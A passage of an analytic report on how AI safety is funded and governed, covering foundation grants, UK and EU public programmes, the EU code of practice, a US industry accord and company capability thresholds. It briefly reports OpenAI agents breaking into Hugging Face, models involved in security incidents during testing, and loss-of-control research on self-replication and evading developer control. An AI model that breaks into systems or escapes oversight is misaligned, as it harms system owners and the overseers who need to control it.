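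The OpenAI Foundation could become a second very large funder. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in early 2026, and has pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, according to Observer. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the pledge has no time frame. The foundation has little experience giving on this scale and gave away only $7.6 million in 2024.

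Much of the OpenAI Foundation's new money is for causes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. In June, the foundation reported that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much is going to model safety and how much to biological threats or young people's use of AI.

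The foundation has a conflict of interest because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. A 1% fall in that value would cost the foundation about $1.3 billion, more than five times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety in 2026. This gives it a financial reason to avoid funding research or campaigns that might slow OpenAI down. The foundation's board also controls the company, so it could reduce some hazards directly, for example by delaying an unsafe model. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, thinks that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity is as important as how the nonprofit uses its wealth, and by that standard a good decision about one model could matter more than a year of grants.

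Other donors may soon have similar conflicts. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That estimate covers all causes, but if 2.5% of the money went to AI safety, that would equal Coefficient's expected giving for 2026. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their market value. Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, relies on a large grant from Coefficient.

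Tying safety funding to AI companies' share prices does less harm if prices fall because AI progress has slowed, since some hazards would then be less urgent. It does much more harm if prices fall because of a serious accident or a shortage of finance while capable models remain in use, because safety groups would lose money just when they had more work to do.

Some funders try to stay financially independent of AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies but by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it pays others to work on. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same, because selling its shares would reduce its stake in a company it is supposed to oversee.

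## Named hazards in public funding, law and company safety rules

Foundations can fund a promising team without deciding which hazard its work addresses. Governments and AI companies more often name the hazards first, in a research agenda, a tender, a law or a safety policy. Naming a hazard can lead to funding even if no one has ranked it against others, because someone then has to test for it or guard against it.

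### British grants and laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies ways to make them safer. According to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its staff choose research areas by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it notably worse, and whether a government-backed body is the best one to work on solutions. Cost is not one of these criteria. The second criterion helps to answer Grilo's objection to the Delphi survey, because it screens out dangers that would be much the same without AI.

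The institute works on six kinds of risk: cyberattacks, misuse of AI's scientific abilities, other crime, autonomous systems that escape human oversight, harm to society as AI spreads, and manipulation of people. Its agenda does not rank them. To study loss of control, for example, researchers borrow fault trees from the nuclear and aviation industries, and they have split the ability of an AI system to copy itself across the internet into 50 test tasks. A contract notice, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025), records that the government paid the French organisation SaferAI £63,542.92 for an outside review of these methods, about 0.1% of the institute's budget that year.

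DSIT (2025), the ministry responsible for the institute, planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 to maintain its existing work. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, equal to half of the £240 million planned for those last four years. The new money is part of a £415 million AI security package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

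| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| Laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £100 million |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which uses AI agents for defence | £60 million |

Biological threats get 40% of this money and cyber threats 31%. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, though credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare computing power.

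Recent incidents probably influenced this spending more than any ranking did. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes mounting pressure on governments after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns came too late to affect the budget, but the testing incidents happened early enough to do so. The biological spending is also easy to defend without a precise estimate of the AI risk, because better surveillance helps against natural outbreaks too.

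The institute's grants also start from named hazards. The Alignment Project pays only for work on misaligned AI. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Reviewers therefore only have to choose between proposals, without comparing misalignment with cyberattacks.

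According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants improved their plans and budgets with the institute's help, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, which received an average of about £450,000 each. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system designed to have few goals of its own. Another went to economists who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

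Fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded. Since the safety researchers in the TASTE experiment agreed poorly about which proposals were better, a different set of reviewers might well have chosen many other projects. The institute could have estimated how much its decisions depended on the choice of reviewers by having two groups score the same sample of applications.

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. The companies are helping to pay for research into whether people can control their products, while a government body chooses what to fund. The AI Security Institute at first expected to open another round in summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year was unlikely, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers will find it hard to build teams around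 the fund without knowing whether it will return.

The Challenge Fund is one of two smaller programmes that cover other hazards. It is worth £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, and gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project for subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. Under the rules described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants should propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a simple test of marginal value, because a grant achieves little if another funder would have paid for the same work.

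The other programme gave seed grants of up to £200,000 to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and society. The AI Security Institute reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. The grants totalled at most £4 million, whereas 12 recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund directed $34 million in 2025. Public funders have good reasons to be careful with taxpayers' money, but this process took a lot of reviewers' time for the amount it awarded.

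### A European tender divided by hazard

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 it invited outside groups to bid for €9.08 million of work assessing the dangers of such models. Of the six lots, Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists five that each cover one kind of risk. The values of the first three come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety groups to bid for such funding.

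| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4–6 | Harmful manipulation; sociotechnical risks; software for testing AI agents | €3.48 million in all |

Sociotechnical risks arise from the way AI and society affect each other. The first three sums are almost equal, so the Commission probably based them on the cost of the work rather than the expected loss from each hazard. The lots on hazards all require similar products, such as workshops to model the risk and tests to measure it, and a set of tests costs roughly the same to build whether the hazard is large or small. An equal split is reasonable for starting to measure several hazards, but money for reducing them should not be divided this way.

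FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot. It will supply descriptions of how an attack could happen, tests based on them, and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

The tests matter more than their price suggests because the AI Office will use them. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, links the work to three articles of the law. Under these, the AI Office can monitor companies and evaluate their models, and the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. Few staff are responsible for this work, with just over 40 people in the office's AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European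 Commission’s AI Office*. With a good test of one hazard, they could direct far more of a company's money than the Commission spent developing the test.

### A small American centre

The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center tests whether commercial models pose cybersecurity dangers or could help create chemical and biological threats. It also studies Chinese models and tracks AI progress.

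*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million and reports a request to raise it to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The administration was therefore prepared to expand one activity while shrinking others, which almost none of the American environmental projects managed. But the first reason it gave for the increase was to speed up AI innovation and secure American dominance of the market, with testing for threats second. The proposal shows that a clear political priority can move money within an agency, but it is not evidence that a ranking of hazards did so.

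Even $28 million is less than Coefficient Giving expected one new grantmaker to direct in a first year, and the centre had not yet received that money. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gave its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. Authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, so as with the EPA, the committee that supports the work does not control its funding.

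### Four risks in the EU code

Laws can also make companies pay for mitigation. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty applies whether or not a company signs.

The code requires every signatory to examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The first four lots of the tender cover the same hazards.

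Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups. They started from the Act, whose preamble gives examples of systemic risks, and considered approaches in other countries. To count as systemic, a risk had to arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU, and be able to spread widely as other businesses build on a model. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks. Two of them, large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research, are not separate items on the final list.

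Negotiators agreed on a list of four systemic risks but did not rank them, and the final text gives no probabilities or scores. A company must also look for other systemic risks itself, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Power centralisation could qualify, but only if a company identified its own influence as a danger.

For each risk, a signatory has to test its model, estimate the danger, and decide in advance what level it would accept. If the danger is above that level, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports all this to the AI Office.

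None of this appears in a public budget, but it can lead companies to spend a lot. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion thinks that ignoring a named risk carries a 10% chance of the maximum fine, €600 million. The expected penalty is €60 million, so a company that cared only about profit would spend up to that much to avoid it, which is more than six times the whole tender. The threat of losing access to European customers could justify spending much more.

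The duty's effect depends on its enforcement. If the company in the example put the chance of a fine at 1%, it would spend no more than €6 million. A legal duty also leads companies to spend money on compliance, which may not be the best use of it. A company gains nothing under the code by spending an extra €10 million on a hazard it has already reduced to an acceptable level, even if that would prevent more harm than any other use of the money.

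### The American accord and its auditors

The United States has no comparable federal duty. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

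The accord names fewer hazards than the European code. Its text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits companies to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. At each company, an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must both check these controls, and a committee of independent board members must receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

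The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
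| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the board committee to meet and review compliance |

These commitments make specific people accountable for the result. A board member who receives an auditor's warning about cyberattacks cannot easily claim ignorance. The commitments also impose a cost on each company, whatever it had planned to spend.

But the auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a weak control could pass. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, so two companies with equally dangerous models could receive very different verdicts. The Associated Press reported in November that the government had not explained how it would monitor compliance. It also quoted Logan Koepke, of the nonprofit Upturn, who asked what role government testing still had if companies were hiring their own evaluators.

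The accord's signatories accept that turning the commitments into law might make sense. Until they become law, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and political displeasure rather than a fine.

### How companies choose their thresholds

Before the accord, the leading companies had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's in its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often. The table compares the versions in force at the end of 2025 with the four risks in the EU code.

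| Hazard | EU code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Named | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Threshold | Under study | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Not separate | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that evades human control | Named | Under study | Not separate | Early version |
| Manipulation | Named | None | None | Threshold |
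| Power centralisation | None | None | None | None |
| Competitive dynamics | None | None | None | None |

OpenAI gave the most explicit criteria. In its framework of April 2025, a hazard gets thresholds only if it passes five tests:

- There is a plausible way for frontier AI to cause the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
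- The harm would be new, in the sense that people could not cause it in the same way without frontier AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy used a similar standard. It covered large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to do so.

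All three companies select hazards by their severity and by how much AI contributes to them, much as the British institute does. None of them requires an estimate of how likely the harm is, or of how much harm a given amount of money would prevent. OpenAI's requirement that hazards be measurable is practical, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

The same demand helps to explain the two empty rows at the bottom of the table. The Delphi panel put competitive dynamics and power centralisation in its top five, but neither is an ability of a model. Engineers can test whether a model will help to make a pathogen, but they can't test it for the risk that a few companies will own most of the world's computing power, because that depends on markets, laws and the owners' behaviour. Rules on manipulation only partly cover false information, which is also in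 the top five.

Self-interest is another possible explanation. A threshold for power centralisation would require a company to restrain itself as it became more successful, so companies have little reason to write one. Both explanations suggest that such a rule would have to come from outside the company, for example from competition law or conditions on government contracts.

### What a crossed threshold pays for

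When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its next level of protection as a precaution, because it could not rule out from its tests that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It added software that blocks dangerous biological and chemical answers, and tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having crossed its "High" threshold for biological and chemical dangers.

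Neither company had to wait for a budget round. Under such a rule, a company can't release the model without the safeguards, so it weighs their cost against the revenue from the release instead of against other safety projects. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and safeguards that satisfy the rule cost $100 million. A delay of more than five days would cost more than the safeguards, so the company will pay for them even if its safety budget for the year has run out.

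This makes thresholds powerful, but like Superfund's cutoff, they trigger no action below the line. They also take effect late for hazards that need years of research. A company can buy filters and better security within months, but if nobody has worked out how to control a very capable system by the time one exists, money will not produce the answer quickly. The company would then have to stop to obey the rule, and that is when it would be most tempted to change the rule.

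### Safety budgets and fixed shares

Research that has to start years before a threshold is reached needs funding early, and companies disclose little about their budgets for it. OpenAI made the best-known public promise in July 2023, when it pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible for this research less than a year later. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share, according to people familiar with its work. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had published no figures on the team's computing use.

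In a 2024 article in the journal Science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. To meet this target, a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI research, 5% of it on safety, would have to raise its safety spending from $500 million to about $3.3 billion.

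A fixed share has advantages over a threshold. It funds work before the danger arrives, grows as a company spends more on capabilities, and does not require anyone to predict which hazard will matter. If a law applied it to every company, complying would not put any company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

It would be efficient only by luck, though, because nobody has shown that the marginal value of safety research justifies a third rather than a tenth or a half. Coefficient Giving has had trouble finding enough people to spend its money well, which suggests that returns could fall sharply if companies multiplied their spending in a single year. A gradual increase would reduce this problem.

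Defining safety research would cause more trouble. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company short of its target could relabel such work as safety research. An auditor would need a rule for work with two purposes, such as counting only projects that the company would not have paid for anyway. The Challenge Fund already asks applicants for something similar, but an auditor would find this rule hard to apply because a company's managers know its plans far better.

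### Rules that companies can rewrite

The most common objection to company thresholds is that the companies that set them can also change them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set thresholds for persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped them. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI promises to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

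Google DeepMind likewise warned that it might adopt some measures only if other companies did the same. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

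That argument may be correct, but it shows why the lack of a threshold for competitive dynamics matters. A race between companies weakens the rules against all the other hazards, so a funder or government that reduced the pressure to race might do more to prevent biological attacks than one that paid for another biological test.

Companies can revise their safety rules to cover new hazards, as Google DeepMind did when it added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. A company that could never change its rules would be limited to the hazards it feared in 2023. But a company may also revise a rule because it has become burdensome, and outsiders need to see the company's reasons to distinguish this from a response to evidence.

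A California law signed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists specific hazards, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that earns that much from its model in an hour or two, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

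### Whether governments or companies used the rankings

Most of these lists could not have been influenced by the Delphi panel or *AI Security Priorities*, because they were finished in 2025, before either ranking came out. The British package and the American accord are better tests of influence, because both appeared in autumn 2026. Both concentrate on cyberattacks and biological threats, which the panel also placed near the top, but as with the foundations' priorities, this match is weak evidence that the rankings influenced them.

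Stronger evidence that the ranking influenced the accord would be a hazard that the panel ranked high and earlier lists left out, such as power centralisation or the race between companies. Neither appears in the passages that list the accord's hazards. Britain's package comes slightly closer, with another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies so that the country depends less on foreign technology. But the government presents that as a policy for growth and security, and British companies could become powerful too.

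Experts have also tried to rank AI hazards in a form governments already use. In Australia, 64 experts assessed five AI threats using the method behind Britain's risk register. They found that general-purpose AI posed national-security risks that existing measures did not adequately address, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). They meant the work to inform a pending decision, as Australia's Productivity Commission had called for a study of gaps in regulation before any new rules for high-risk AI. Australia now has an AI safety institute, which contributes to the Alignment Project. But Britain, Canada and the United States set up similar bodies before the Australian survey, so Australia may have been following them rather than responding to the survey.

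The Singapore AI Safety Institute addressed funding more directly. Singapore's government organised the expert meeting behind the 2026 consensus to drive public and private investment in safety research. The document sets out research areas that a funder could turn into a call for proposals, but it does not commit anyone to fund them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia's funding of the Delphi survey is still the clearest case of a company paying for a ranking. The bank does not build frontier models, so it could use the results to decide which AI systems to buy and what to demand from their suppliers, but not to set a laboratory's research budget.
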